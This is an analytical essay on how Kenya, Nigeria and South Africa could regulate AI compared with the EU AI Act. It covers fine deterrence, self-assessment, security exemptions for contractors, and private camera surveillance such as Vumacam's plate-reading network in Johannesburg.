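South Africa is leaning towards regulation by sector, according to TechCabal, though the government has withdrawn its draft policy and no official text settles the matter. Some of this regulation already exists. The health products regulator oversees medical devices, including software. Under the National Credit Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the main reason in writing if the applicant asks, whether an employee or a program made the decision. So the credit-scoring tool already has a supervisor there that understands lending.

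Some high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, have no strong regulator. Several regulators would also need AI specialists at once, in a country whose data protection regulator can't keep the ones it trains. A small technical team shared by the credit, health and data regulators would probably use scarce specialists better than a separate team in each.

### When a fine deters

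Suppose a firm cares only about money. Complying costs C, the fine is F, and the chance of paying the fine is p. Breaking the law then costs p × F on average, so the firm complies only if

p × F > C, or p > C/F

If complying costs €10,000 and the fine is €100,000, the chance of being caught must exceed 10% for the firm to comply. If the fine is smaller than the cost of complying, the firm breaks the law even if an inspector catches it every time.

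Kenya's highest fine for a single offence is KSh 5 million (about €33,000 at 150 shillings to the euro), according to the Parliament of Kenya's digest. The cost of compliance is harder to establish. A 2021 study for the European Commission by the consultancies ICF and Wavestone and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated that setting up a quality management system from nothing costs €193,000 to €330,000. African discussions of the EU Act often quote this range as though it applied to every high-risk system. Adding a year's upkeep, about €71,000, to the upper estimate gives the widely quoted "€400,000". A company that already has a quality management system, as most makers of medical devices do, pays far less.

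The same study estimated that meeting the requirements on an individual system, such as documentation, human oversight and accuracy, costs about €29,000. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Kenya's bill doesn't require a quality management system, so the per-system figures are the better guide to its costs. They reflect European wages, so the table includes an illustrative cost of €10,000 for the same work in Nairobi.

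| Compliance cost (C) | Chance of a fine needed | Chance needed if the firm must also comply afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 (illustration) | 30% | 23% |
| €29,000 | 88% | 47% |
| €23,850 to €40,400 | 72% to impossible | 42% to 55% |
| €193,000 to €330,000 | Impossible | 85% to 91% |

The last column accounts for enforcement notices, which the simple formula leaves out. The Commissioner can issue a notice as well as seek a fine, so a firm may pay the fine and then have to comply anyway. Its expected cost of not complying is p × (F + C), and the threshold falls to C/(F + C), which is always below 100%. An order that the regulator follows up therefore encourages compliance more than a modest rise in the fine. A firm can also commit several offences at once. Skipping the risk assessment, the workforce assessment and the disclosures could cost up to KSh 11 million in all, which lowers the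 simple threshold for a compliance cost of €29,000 from 88% to 40%.

Any of these thresholds is far above what a Kenyan regulator is likely to manage. The KSh 5 million fine requires a criminal conviction, so somebody has to inspect the firm, spot the breach, prosecute and win. If the regulator inspected a fifth of all firms each year, spotted half the breaches and prosecuted half of those, and courts convicted in 80% of cases, an offender's chance of being fined would be 4%. The data protection office, which can impose penalties without a conviction, seems to have issued seven in a year in which it registered nearly 7,000 organisations. Even if only one in twenty of those organisations had broken the law, an offender's chance of a penalty would have been about 2%. At 2%, a KSh 5 million fine makes it worth spending about €660 on compliance.

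The threat of prison changes this calculation, at least for directors and officers, because the two-year maximum in clause 35 also applies to those who knew of the offence and did not exercise due diligence. If the chance of conviction is 4% and complying costs €29,000, the total penalty would have to feel as bad as losing €725,000 to deter them. Some directors in Nairobi would pay that much to stay out of prison, but a director in California would hardly think about the risk. A judge may well be unwilling to jail anyone over missing paperwork. The threat also falls hardest on the start-ups that the senators in Ngugi's October report were worried about.

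Reputational pressure works best on well-known firms. A large bank might spend €29,000 on compliance to avoid bad headlines, but a small loan app can change its name, and its customers may have nowhere else to borrow.

A flat maximum fine is too small to deter a big company and could bankrupt a small one. Nigeria's bill is better because it sets the limit at ₦10 million (about $6,500) or 2% of the company's yearly revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. The 2% limit exceeds a €29,000 compliance cost once Nigerian revenue passes about €1.5 million. NITDA can impose the penalty itself after an investigation, without a criminal trial. It can also order a company to compensate victims and hand over the profits from the violation. If those profits include the money the company saved by not complying, even a small fine can deter violations, for the same reason as in the table's last column.

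Europe's rule for small companies has a similar weakness to Kenya's. A firm with a turnover of €1 million can be fined at most €30,000, barely more than the estimated cost of complying for one system. For a company that could be fined the full €15 million, a 2.2% chance of that fine would justify spending up to €330,000 on compliance.

### Whether companies should check themselves

Critics object that self-assessment hands regulation to industry. The provider decides whether its own product passes, and companies with the money to send engineers to committee meetings have the most influence over the standards. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen inside the standards bodies. These bodies have relatively little expertise in discrimination, although they know a great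 deal about electrical safety.

New York City's experience suggests how a duty on companies can fail when nobody enforces it. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Some of the others may have used no such tool, or one the law doesn't cover. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, which makes it very hard to police from outside. Fines start at no more than $500, and with fines that small and a low chance of being caught, few published audits are roughly what we would expect.

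However, paying an outside certifier does not guarantee compliance either. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, the certifier it paid, approved its quality system. State inspectors found the fraud in 2010, when they followed up surgeons' reports of unusual numbers of ruptures.

A small office also can't check every system in advance. If a reviewer needs two weeks for each system, ten reviewers can clear about 250 a year. Kenya's high-risk tier covers all of seven sectors and could easily contain thousands of systems. Companies would wait months for approval, and some would offer bribes to shorten the wait. With self-assessment, the company does the first round of checks and makes written statements that an inspector can test. Proving that a lender's accuracy figures are false is usually easier than proving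 that its software harmed a particular borrower.

Self-assessment probably suits a state with few inspectors, provided they check some of the assessments. Kenya's bill would need a few additions for this to work. A named director should sign each assessment, and the company should file it when the system goes into use, so that the Commissioner's office can find it without a search. The Commissioner should pick some systems for audit at random, because an office that waits for complaints will rarely hear from borrowers who don't know that software refused them. Even a very small office could do twenty random audits a year and publish the results.

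## Public-sector duties and exemptions when a private firm does the state's work

Random audits would treat a ministry and a loan company alike, but much of the EU Act treats the public and private sectors differently. It puts special duties on public bodies because people can't switch police forces the way they can switch banks. Its public-sector exemptions free the state from all or part of the law, usually for security reasons.

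Public-sector duties and exemptions can both go wrong when a private company does the state's work. A duty written for public bodies may not cover a company that has the same power over people. Suppose the law requires the police to justify their face recognition cameras, and a security company installs the same cameras at the gate of a housing estate. A visitor whom the software mistakes for a wanted burglar is in trouble whoever runs the cameras, but the company did not have to justify using them.

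An exemption may extend too far. If the law exempts the intelligence service from inspection, a company that supplies the service may claim the same exemption, and may keep claiming it after selling the same product to a shopping centre.

Adding "or on behalf of a public authority" to a duty stops a ministry from escaping the duty by hiring a contractor, but adding the same words to an exemption exempts the contractor too. Anyone copying the phrase needs to check whether it came from a duty or an exemption.

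### Where the EU Act asks who is acting

Whether live face recognition is banned can depend on who uses it. Article 5(1)(h) bans it in publicly accessible spaces only "for the purposes of law enforcement". A supermarket that scans customers' faces to catch shoplifters is outside the ban, even though a shop counts as a publicly accessible space whoever owns it.

The AI Act's definition of "law enforcement" includes work that others do on behalf of law enforcement authorities, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A private body can itself be an authority if national law gives it public powers to investigate crimes or carry out sentences. So a city can't avoid the ban by paying a company to watch the screens, and a company that runs a prison under statute may count as an authority.

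Police who rely on one of the exceptions have further duties, none of which apply to the supermarket. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for, and they must notify two regulators of each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. A match alone may not be the basis for a decision with adverse legal effects on a person.

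The EU had reasons to draw the line there. Under the GDPR, companies already need a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to identify people by their faces, and the Act leaves that rule in place. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over cameras used to identify people whom courts had barred from its shops. Police work falls under a separate directive with looser rules, so a new ban was more useful for police. The EU's powers also played a part. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the police ban rests on the EU's power over data protection, while most of the other bans rest on its power over the single market.

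This arrangement depends on both the Act's ban and a data protection authority willing to fine a private firm such as a supermarket, so a country that copies only the ban would not reproduce it.

Some of the high-risk categories in Annex III also depend on who uses the system. Software that decides who gets public benefits is high-risk when it is used by a public authority or on its behalf. The entries for policing, border control and the courts have similar wording. A charity that uses the same software to share out its own money falls outside the benefits entry. The entries for schools, employers and lenders don't mention who makes the decision, so they cover public and private users equally.

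Under Article 49, public authorities and those acting for them must record their use of a high-risk system in the EU database. Most private deployers don't have to, although the provider still registers the product. For policing, migration and border control, the entries go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. This restriction depends on the area of use, so it also covers a contractor's system.

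Before anyone acts on a face match, two competent people must normally confirm it separately. EU or national law can exempt police and border guards if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate, but it can't exempt private users such as security guards. Like most high-risk duties, this one won't apply until December 2027.

EU lawmakers noticed the gap for private firms in at least one clause. The ban on social scoring originally covered only public authorities, as a 2021 presentation published by the Council of the EU shows, but the final version covers everyone. A company that scores people's behaviour and punishes them for it in an unrelated setting therefore breaks the law, just as a city government would.

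### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act when they are used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers contractors as well as ministries.

This wording probably responds to a case that governments lost in the EU's Court of Justice in 2020. The campaign group Privacy International had challenged a British practice of ordering telecoms companies to hand bulk data to the intelligence agencies. The governments argued that national security was outside EU law, but the court held that EU privacy rules still applied because private companies were processing the data. Under the AI Act, it would be much harder to win with the argument that EU rules apply because a private company does the work.

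There is a reasonable case for letting contractors share this exemption, because inspectors barred from the defence ministry could otherwise read the same secrets in its supplier's office. But the exclusion applies only "in so far" as the use is exclusively for those purposes. If the intelligence service lends its system to the police for a burglary case, the Act applies to that use.

It is hard for an inspector to check whether the use really is exclusive, because only the agency and its supplier know, and neither has much reason to say. A European inspector can at least turn to independent courts and a fairly strong press. Kenya's AI Commissioner, whom the President could remove on a minister's recommendation, would be in a weaker position to insist on an answer.

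### Kenya's bill

Kenya's drafters did not copy the EU's national security exclusion or its ban on live face recognition by the police. The bill has no general public-sector exemption, and under clause 34 any "public entity" that uses AI, including a county government, must comply with the Act.

Latif dismisses clause 34 as "a compliance statement, not a governance framework". She wants each government agency to publish a register of the AI it uses and to assess systems before buying them, and she recommends Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as a model. She is right about purchasing, because clause 26 requires an assessment only before deployment, when the ministry may already have signed a five-year contract. But the Canadian directive was written for federal departments, so copying it would not cover the security company at the estate gate.

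Clause 34 is also more useful than Latif suggests. The EU defines a deployer as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". Kenya's version, in the clauses that Oraro reproduces, mentions only a "natural or legal person". A ministry's lawyers could argue that a government department isn't a legal person and so isn't a deployer, but Clause 34 makes that argument very hard to win.

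Three clauses treat the public sector differently from everyone else, and they use different words to do it.

- Under clause 26(2), the Commissioner must review the assessments for systems "used in the public sector".
- Clause 34 applies to a "public entity" that uses AI.
- Under clause 35(1)(g), it is an offence to use AI "in the public sector" contrary to the Act and so harm public benefit or rights.

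The bill defines neither term. Suppose a county hires a company to run face recognition at its bus stations. The company isn't a public entity, so clause 34 doesn't apply to it, and the county might say that the company is the one using the system. But the system seems to be "used in the public sector", so the company would probably need a review and could commit the offence. Either way, the company is a deployer and has the ordinary high-risk duties. The main uncertainty is whether the county shares responsibility, which matters most if the company goes bankrupt or leaves the country.

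The security company at the housing estate is not part of the "public sector" under any reading of the term. It must still assess the risks and the effect on human rights, because clause 26 applies to every deployer of a high-risk system, and clause 25 lists "security" without limiting it to the police. The Kenyan text is broader than the EU's on this point, but the Commissioner has no duty to read the company's assessment.

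The penalties also differ. Misusing AI in the public sector in a way that harms people's rights carries a fine of up to KSh 5 million or two years in prison. A private company that discriminates against people by ignoring the Commissioner's ethical guidelines faces a fine of at most KSh 1 million or six months in prison. The company could face the higher penalty if it also skipped its risk assessment, but not if it completed the assessment and then used the system unfairly.

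The public-sector review could also overwhelm the office. Kenya has more than 20,000 public primary schools, along with public hospitals and 47 county governments, and any of them might adopt a high-risk tool. The bill sets no deadline for the Commissioner's review and doesn't require it to be finished before the system is used. The Commissioner could spend most of the year reading schools' forms while the estate company's assessment went unreviewed.

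Unlike the EU's, the bill's public register (clause 27) has no hidden section, so the police's face recognition would appear in it alongside a bank's credit tool. The register would probably be more complete for the state than for companies, because the Commissioner would learn from the reviews which systems public bodies use.

The minister could still create a security exemption later, through the power to write exceptions to the ban. An exception for "preventing terrorism" would cover private companies as well as the police, unless the regulation named the agencies that could use it.

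Leaving out a security exemption altogether also causes problems. The National Intelligence Service would be legally required to let the Commissioner's staff inspect its systems and to have those systems listed publicly. It would almost certainly refuse, and the Commissioner would have no clause to cite on where the refusal should stop. A narrow exemption, with a judge or a parliamentary committee checking its use, would probably protect people better than a rule that everyone expects the service to ignore.

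### Nigeria's bill

Nigeria's bill comes closer to treating the state and private firms alike. Its AI principles bind "any person or public institution", and its definition of "artificial intelligence agents" includes public institutions and foreign companies whose systems people use in Nigeria. The AI chapter has no exemption for national security or policing.

Nigeria's National Assembly defines a public institution with a list that runs from ministries and agencies to "parastatals, organisations, public corporations". A court would probably limit "organisations" to bodies that belong to the government, although the word alone could include a private hospital. Judges normally read a general word in light of the words around it, and the list ends with "any other Government autonomous or semi-autonomous institutions".

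This definition matters more outside the AI chapter. Section 62 requires every public institution to have an information security policy, tested backups and a disaster recovery plan, and to report on them to NITDA, the IT agency that would also regulate AI. A private school that keeps the same kind of pupil records as a public one has none of these duties, though the data protection law requires everyone to keep personal data secure. If a ministry hires a company to store its records, the ministry remains responsible, and it can pass the requirements on by contract.

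Enforcement against the state looks weak. The largest fines depend on revenue, and a ministry has none in the ordinary sense, so its fine presumably could not exceed ₦10 million, while a large contractor doing the same work could owe far more. The minister also publishes the yearly report on how well AI systems comply with standards, so a member of the government would be reporting on other ministries' systems.

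### Exemptions in the data protection laws

Neither AI bill has a security exemption of its own, but both require AI users to follow the national data protection law, and those laws have exemptions. Under clause 28 of Kenya's bill, anyone using AI for important decisions must "comply with the Data Protection Act" by offering human intervention and a chance to contest the result. If the police are exempt from that Act, their lawyers could argue that the clause imposes no duty on them. A court might reject the argument because the clause itself lists the safeguards. The drafters could have avoided the question by writing the right to these safeguards directly into the AI bill.

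The GDPR doesn't cover police work, but the EU adopted a separate directive on police data at the same time. Most of the African laws modelled on the GDPR have no companion law on police data, so copying the exemption leaves a gap that doesn't exist in Europe.

Kenya's Data Protection Act has the widest exemption of the three. Section 51 exempts processing that is "necessary for national security or public interest", whoever does it. Some basic principles still apply, including the duties to process data lawfully, collect no more than necessary and keep it secure. Regulations from 2021 treat the armed forces, the intelligence service and the police as acting for national security whenever they carry out their mandates. Anyone else, including a private contractor, can get the exemption on national security grounds only by applying to the minister for a certificate.

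Nigeria's 2023 Act lifts most duties when a "competent authority" processes data to fight crime, control a public health emergency or protect national security. The basic principles, the need for a legal basis and the rules on data breaches still apply. A private company isn't a competent authority, so it can't claim this exemption for its own purposes. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that handles data on the authority's instructions.

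South Africa's POPIA explicitly extends the exemption to contractors. Section 6 excludes processing "by or on behalf of a public body" for national security or for investigating crime, but only to the extent that other legislation provides adequate safeguards. This makes the exemption safer than Kenya's, because the police or their contractor must be able to name the law that protects people in POPIA's place. The condition is only useful if the Information Regulator or a court tests it, and disputes about it seem to be rare.

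### One camera system, four users

Suppose four users have identical cameras that compare every passing face with a watchlist and send an alert when they find a match. The table shows how each AI law or bill would treat each user.

| Who runs the cameras | EU Act | Kenya's bill | Nigeria's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police | Banned, except for three purposes and with approval for each use | High-risk once regulations exist; the Commissioner must review the assessments | General duties scaled to the risk; no ban |
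| A company that the police hired | Same as the police | High-risk duties; a review if "public sector" includes contractors | Same duties; a large company risks a higher fine |
| A company guarding a housing estate | No ban; high-risk duties from December 2027 | High-risk duties; nobody has to review the assessments | Same as the police's contractor |
| A company supplying an intelligence agency | Outside the Act if the use is only for national security | High-risk duties; no exemption | Same as the police's contractor; no exemption |

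The EU column varies most from row to row. The police cannot avoid the ban by hiring a company, because it also applies to their contractor. The ban does not cover the estate company, but a visitor can complain to a data protection authority, which can order the company to stop. The intelligence supplier is outside the Act and mostly outside EU data protection law.

The rules in the African columns hardly change, which would be a strength if someone enforced them. For now neither bill is law, so only the data protection laws apply. In Kenya, these laws almost reverse the European pattern. The estate company needs a legal basis for scanning faces and probably a data protection impact assessment, while the police can rely on the security exemption. Nigeria's position is similar, though its police keep a few more duties. This would seem backwards to someone worried mainly about abuse by the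 state, because the police have fewer duties than the company.

An arrangement can also easily move from one row to another. If the police give the estate company their watchlist and ask for alerts, the company is working on their behalf and the EU ban applies. If the company builds its own list and calls the police when it finds a match, it is probably acting for itself, and the ban doesn't apply. The police learn the same thing in both cases. Kenya's AI bill would avoid this problem by putting both arrangements in the high-risk tier. But once the alert reaches the police, the data protection exemption covers what they do with it. Camera networks in African cities often mix public and private users in this way.

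### Private firms that provide public services

Defenders of the EU model can reply that it already deals with private providers. Article 27 requires an impact assessment before the first use of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty falls on public bodies and "private entities providing public services". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* adds that it covers anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, who will supervise it and how people can complain, and then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

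The duty to carry out an impact assessment covers private providers of public services, so a private clinic can't avoid it by pointing out that it isn't a state hospital. But this wording applies only to the impact assessment. The duty to register the use of a system covers public authorities and those acting for them, so a private school must assess its admissions software but doesn't have to register its use. The ban on live face recognition doesn't apply to private providers unless they act for the police.

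The Act doesn't define "private entities providing public services" either. The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, describes such firms as "linked to tasks in the public interest" and gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. The list is open, so a court could add policing and security, which it doesn't mention. But a court could just as well decide that guarding a housing estate is an ordinary business, because it mainly benefits the people who pay for it.

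On a narrow reading, a company provides a public service only if the state has given it the task through a law, a contract or a subsidy. On a broad reading, a company qualifies by the nature of its service, so any school or clinic counts. The preamble slightly favours the broad reading, since its examples include private education and healthcare without requiring a contract. In much of Europe the choice rarely matters, because the state licenses or funds most private schools and hospitals, so they would count on either reading.

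The choice between the narrow and broad readings matters far more where the state has not hired the private provider. A low-fee school in an informal settlement in Nairobi may be unsubsidized and unregistered. On the narrow reading it has no duty to assess its software, even though its pupils may have no public school nearby. On the broad reading it has the same duty as a large private hospital, and so might a tutor who marks homework with an app. European courts will seldom have to decide the point, so their rulings would give a Kenyan official little help. That weakens Almada's argument that a country can free-ride on European guidance, at least for providers the state has not hired.

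Neither Kenya's nor Nigeria's bill keeps the EU phrase about public services. Both put the assessment duty on everyone, in Nigeria's case in proportion to the risk, so the school and the estate company are covered without anyone having to show that they provide a public service. This is better for people facing a powerful private firm, but it puts a heavier burden on everyone else, because the EU phrase also exempts firms whose systems matter less, such as an employer that screens a few job applicants.

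Kenya and South Africa have legal wording that would suit an AI law better than the EU's. Kenya's Access to Information Act of 2016 applies to private bodies that use public funds, perform public functions, provide public services, or hold information of significant public interest about human rights or public safety. The last category could cover the estate company even though it has no link to the state. South Africa's POPIA defines a "public body" to include any institution that performs a public function under legislation. South Africa's Constitutional Court went further in its 2013 and 2014 rulings on the payment of social grants. It treated Cash Paymaster Services, a private company, as an organ of state for that work and held it accountable to the public.

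Most of these definitions still require a function, fund or statute that connects the company to the state. For face recognition, a simpler solution is a rule that applies regardless of who uses the technology. A ban on live face recognition in places open to the public, with exceptions that name both the purpose and the agency, would treat the police, their contractor and a shopping centre alike. The EU made the same change when it extended its social scoring ban to everyone. A gated estate may not count as open to the public, so the rule would also have to mention the estate's entrances and shared roads.

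Exemptions, by contrast, should name the user as precisely as possible. A company working for an intelligence agency should be exempt only for that contract, and should lose the exemption when it sells the system to anyone else. Kenya's certificates are a possible starting point, because each one identifies a company that has asked to share the state's exemption. If the minister had to report the number of certificates to Parliament each year and show the companies' names to a committee in private, legislators could at least see how widely the exemption had been extended.

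## AI in private policing

Security companies with cameras are common in South Africa, and their guards outnumber the police by more than four to one. allAfrica's *Is South Africa's Police-to-Population Ratio Falling?* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, uses the latest annual reports to count 633,789 employed guards and 151,301 police officers. Mabena's *Private security 'opens door to crime'* (2026) gives a similar total and reports 17,146 active security companies. The police figure covers only the national service, but adding the roughly 15,000 staff of the six metropolitan police services still leaves nearly four guards per officer. The national service has lost about 6,000 officers since 2012, while the population has grown by 11 million.

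Figures for Kenya and Nigeria are much rougher. Kenyan officials and trade bodies have put the number of private guards at about half a million or more, compared with just over 100,000 police officers. In the mid-2000s Rita Abrahamsen and Michael Williams, who study international security, estimated that Nigeria had about 100,000 guards. Later estimates are far higher, but none rests on a published count. Nigeria has about 370,000 police officers on paper. More than 100,000 of them were reportedly protecting politicians and other VIPs when President Bola Tinubu ordered an end to the practice in November 2025, so the public police have also done some of Nigeria's private policing.

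### How guards and police work together

In *Security Beyond the State* (2011), based on research in Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and South Africa, Abrahamsen and Williams found companies, police and city governments working in mixed networks, rather than private guards simply replacing a retreating police force. In Nigeria, where guards may not carry guns, companies arrange for armed police to accompany them. In central Cape Town, property owners paid an extra levy for private guards, who worked closely with the city's officers and the national police.

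The anthropologist Tessa Diphoorn spent about twenty months with Durban's armed response officers, the private guards who drive out when a client's alarm goes off. *Twilight Policing* (2016) describes them stopping and questioning people on public streets, often with the tacit support of the police. Much of the cooperation depended on personal ties, since many company owners and managers were former police officers. Diphoorn later found similar cooperation in Nairobi, where companies provided the cars and police the guns for joint patrols.

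A legal test of whether a company acts "on behalf of" the police works well when there is a contract or a written instruction. But an officer who sends a number plate to a guard he used to work with leaves much less evidence, and neither man has a reason to tell an inspector about it.

### Vumacam's cameras in Johannesburg

Vumacam, a Johannesburg company, puts up cameras beside public roads. Security companies and government law enforcement agencies pay Vumacam a monthly fee for live video from the cameras they choose, according to Juta's *CCTV Monitoring and POPIA*. Residents presumably pay through their security subscriptions.

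*Here's how Johannesburg security cameras track you*, by the journalist Swart, gives the most detailed account of the system as it stood in about 2021. Some 2,262 cameras read the number plate of every passing car, about 9.68 million times a day. The system saved each reading for 30 days with the date, time and place. It also checked the plate against several lists of wanted vehicles and alerted a security company's control room if it found a match.

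The lists are the weakest part of the design. The national police keep one, and officers must open a case or enquiry before adding a vehicle to it. The security companies keep the others. Vumacam told Swart that it could not control what went into the companies' lists or guarantee their accuracy, and it refused to say how many there were. It required its clients to hold a security licence, log in with two-factor authentication and give a reason or case number for each search. Vumacam's chief executive later told ITWeb that the company monitors and audits what its clients load onto the system.

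Swart concluded from Vumacam's marketing material that anyone with access could enter a plate, wanted or not, and see which cameras the car had passed in the last 30 days. Vumacam denied that this was tracking, saying that it recorded plates, not people, and had no link to the government's register of vehicle owners. The police do have access to that register, so they can still identify a car's owner from its plate.

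Besides recognising plates, the software has algorithms that "alert on public behaviour", according to the chief executive. In a statement carried by IT-Online, Vumacam said its street cameras had no facial recognition and that it did not intend to build databases on particular citizens. Juta mentions reports of another company, a local security firm, using a face recognition platform called Scarface.

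Police officers can track a car through Vumacam's camera network more easily than they can obtain a phone's location records, which a phone company may release only on a court order. Vumacam's written policy promised to give the police data only on a subpoena, but the company told Swart that officers needed "neither a case number nor court order" to search for a vehicle of interest. The policy may have referred to stored footage and the statement to live alerts. In September 2020 AI Surveillance, a Vumacam client, said that officers gave it registration numbers, which it added to its own list, and that it told the police when the cameras detected the cars.

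At the time, Vumacam argued that it "is not a state actor" and that the legal principles limiting state power therefore did not apply to it. That argument has become harder to accept as the state has become a large customer. According to Vumacam's *Gauteng Provincial Government*, Johannesburg connected its operations centre to the platform in July 2023, and the province of Gauteng signed up in February 2024. ITWeb's *Thousands of cameras to help catch Ekurhuleni killer* (2026) reported that the province had access to 7,271 Vumacam cameras and 960 of its own in 2025/26. Nearly nine in ten of the cameras available to it therefore belonged to a private company. Uses have also widened beyond looking for hijackers, and the city's waste company now uses the platform to catch people dumping rubbish illegally.

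There is a serious case for the network. The province offered it to detectives investigating the deaths of nine women in Ekurhuleni, east of Johannesburg, and a record of which cars passed a place on a given night is clearly useful in such an investigation. The province's own cameras cannot easily replace it, because SAnews' *Protect public infrastructure* (2026) reports that vandals had disabled several of them by June 2026.

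### What the courts, the city and the regulator have decided

Vumacam needs permits from the Johannesburg Roads Agency to put up its camera poles. In June 2020 the agency stopped considering them, arguing that the company wanted to spy on innocent people and that no law regulated cameras in public places. Vumacam went to the High Court and won. de Gouveia and Robertson (2020), in *Vumacam (Pty) Ltd v Johannesburg Roads Agency and Others*, explain that the judge ruled narrowly. The by-laws obliged the agency to grant a permit to anyone who met the listed conditions, which did not include protecting privacy. The agency could not suspend its duties until Parliament or the council passed a better law.

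The judge accepted that the privacy argument might have merit but did not rule on it. He noted that neither the agency nor the campaigners supporting it could name an office where Vumacam could have sought approval to collect the data. The main duties in POPIA, South Africa's data protection law, had taken effect only seven weeks earlier. The agency missed the court's seven-day deadline and then lost its bid to appeal, de Gouveia reported.

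Johannesburg tried again in February 2025 with a by-law covering every camera that could see a public space, including those on private houses. According to SAPOA, the property owners' association, owners would have needed the city's written approval, renewed every year, to install or use a camera. SAPOA and the campaign group OUTA went to court, Vumacam objected to parts of the text, and the council repealed the by-law. Like Kenya's high-risk tier, the by-law treated a homeowner's single camera and a network of thousands alike. A by-law limited to networks that sell access to others would have affected very few operators and been much easier to defend.

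The Information Regulator has concentrated on gated communities. Its draft code of conduct covers estate managers, guarding firms and the companies that supply their technology. Werksmans' *CCTV Footage* (2026) reports that the draft criticises estates that install cameras without an impact assessment, and that it would limit the use of footage to access control and security. The code would help visitors to estates, but it's unclear whether it would cover cameras on ordinary streets. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether scanning every car in Johannesburg is lawful.

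### Police systems bought from vendors

Kenya's best-known camera system belongs to the police. Safaricom, the country's largest phone company, built the "safe city" network with equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, under a 2014 contract worth about KSh 15 billion. The company installed about 1,800 cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa and linked them to police command centres.

Here the purchaser is known, and the main obstacle is the security exemption in Kenya's data protection law, which leaves the Data Commissioner little to enforce against the police. Safaricom must keep the data secure but can refer most other questions to its client.

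In Ethiopia, by contrast, the supplier may be part of the state. The government opened its first unstaffed "smart police station" in February 2026. People can report crimes and pay fines there at any hour, with officers helping by video link from a central station. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Ethiopia* (2026), the first reports did not mention AI, but later ones described AI-driven kiosks. The Ethiopian AI Institute had already worked with the federal police to build their crime-reporting app, and the national AI policy makes the same institute responsible for developing standards. The institute would have a conflict of interest in judging faults in software it had helped to write.

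The right to human review in Ethiopia's data protection law probably doesn't apply to a kiosk that only records a complaint and passes it to an officer. It would matter more if the software ranked complaints and the police ignored the lowest-ranked ones. Blavatnik School of Government researchers found no publicly reported case involving AI in Ethiopian criminal proceedings, so the courts have not tested this right.

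South African cities also run their own cameras. Adams (2026), in *Watching the watchers*, criticises Cape Town's expanding network for its vague safeguards, which suggests that public ownership alone doesn't solve the problem.

### Wrong matches

Neither Vumacam nor the Kenyan police appear to have published an error rate. Vumacam's *About us* page reports 12 million plate readings and about 55,000 flagged vehicles a day, but only "multiple interceptions and arrests per week". Even if "multiple" meant 100, the roughly 385,000 flags a week would amount to 3,850 for each interception or arrest. Many flags must be repeat sightings of the same car, and guards may choose to ignore others, but a great many could still be mistakes.

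If the software wrongly matched one plate in 1,000 to a wanted vehicle, it would produce about 12,000 false flags a day, or 22% of the total. That share seems plausible. In a randomised trial by the police in Vallejo, California, published in 2018, more than a third of the alerts from fixed plate readers were misreadings. Even a correct reading can flag an innocent driver, because criminals copy other people's plates and companies may forget to remove a recovered car from a list. These errors are dangerous for drivers when they lead to stops by armed guards.

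Face recognition has better evidence, though none of it comes from African streets. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the London police's live system in 2022. At the recommended setting, with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the system found 89% of the listed people who walked past and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. If 60,000 people passed a camera in a day and six of them were on the list, the system would flag about five of the six and ten people who weren't on it, so about two-thirds of its alerts would be wrong.

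The laboratory found no significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting, but at lower settings the system wrongly flagged black people more often. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST found that many algorithms falsely matched photographs of people from West and East Africa far more often than those of Eastern Europeans, in some cases a hundred times as often. Algorithms have improved since, but a security company can still buy an old one or choose a low setting, and no South African body routinely checks for either.

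### Rich and poor areas

Vumacam's business model favours areas where residents can pay a security company. Its page on the Gauteng agreement mentions a commitment to focus on townships, informal settlements and hostels, which implies that coverage there was thin before 2024. The province says it has put its own cameras in townships as well as business districts. Nobody seems to have published a map that would allow a proper comparison of camera coverage by income. Basimanyane and Gandhi noted in a University of Pretoria study that basic information is scarce even for gated estates. Their best figure was from 2008, when 80% of security estates in Pretoria's eastern suburbs had cameras at the gate.

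Unequal coverage could leave poorer people with less protection at home and, if they work in the suburbs, under closer watch there. Plate readers mostly record drivers, so they may miss a domestic worker who arrives by minibus taxi. Software that flags people for standing around is more likely to pick her out while she waits for a ride home.

### Effects on crime

The best general evidence on cameras is a 2019 review by the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues, which covered forty years of studies comparing areas with cameras to similar areas without them. Crime fell by about 13% relative to the comparison areas. The effect was clearest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime, which is what many South African households fear most. Most of the studies came from Britain and the United States. In a 2011 experiment in Virginia, Cynthia Lum and colleagues randomly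 assigned patrols with plate readers to half of 30 high-crime spots and found no reduction in crime.

Most African evidence that AI policing systems reduce crime comes from the companies selling them. Huawei reported that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. In 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, compared this claim with police statistics and found a much smaller fall in Nairobi, followed by increases that took reported crime above its earlier level. Neither finding proves much, because reported crime also depends on how many victims go to the police.

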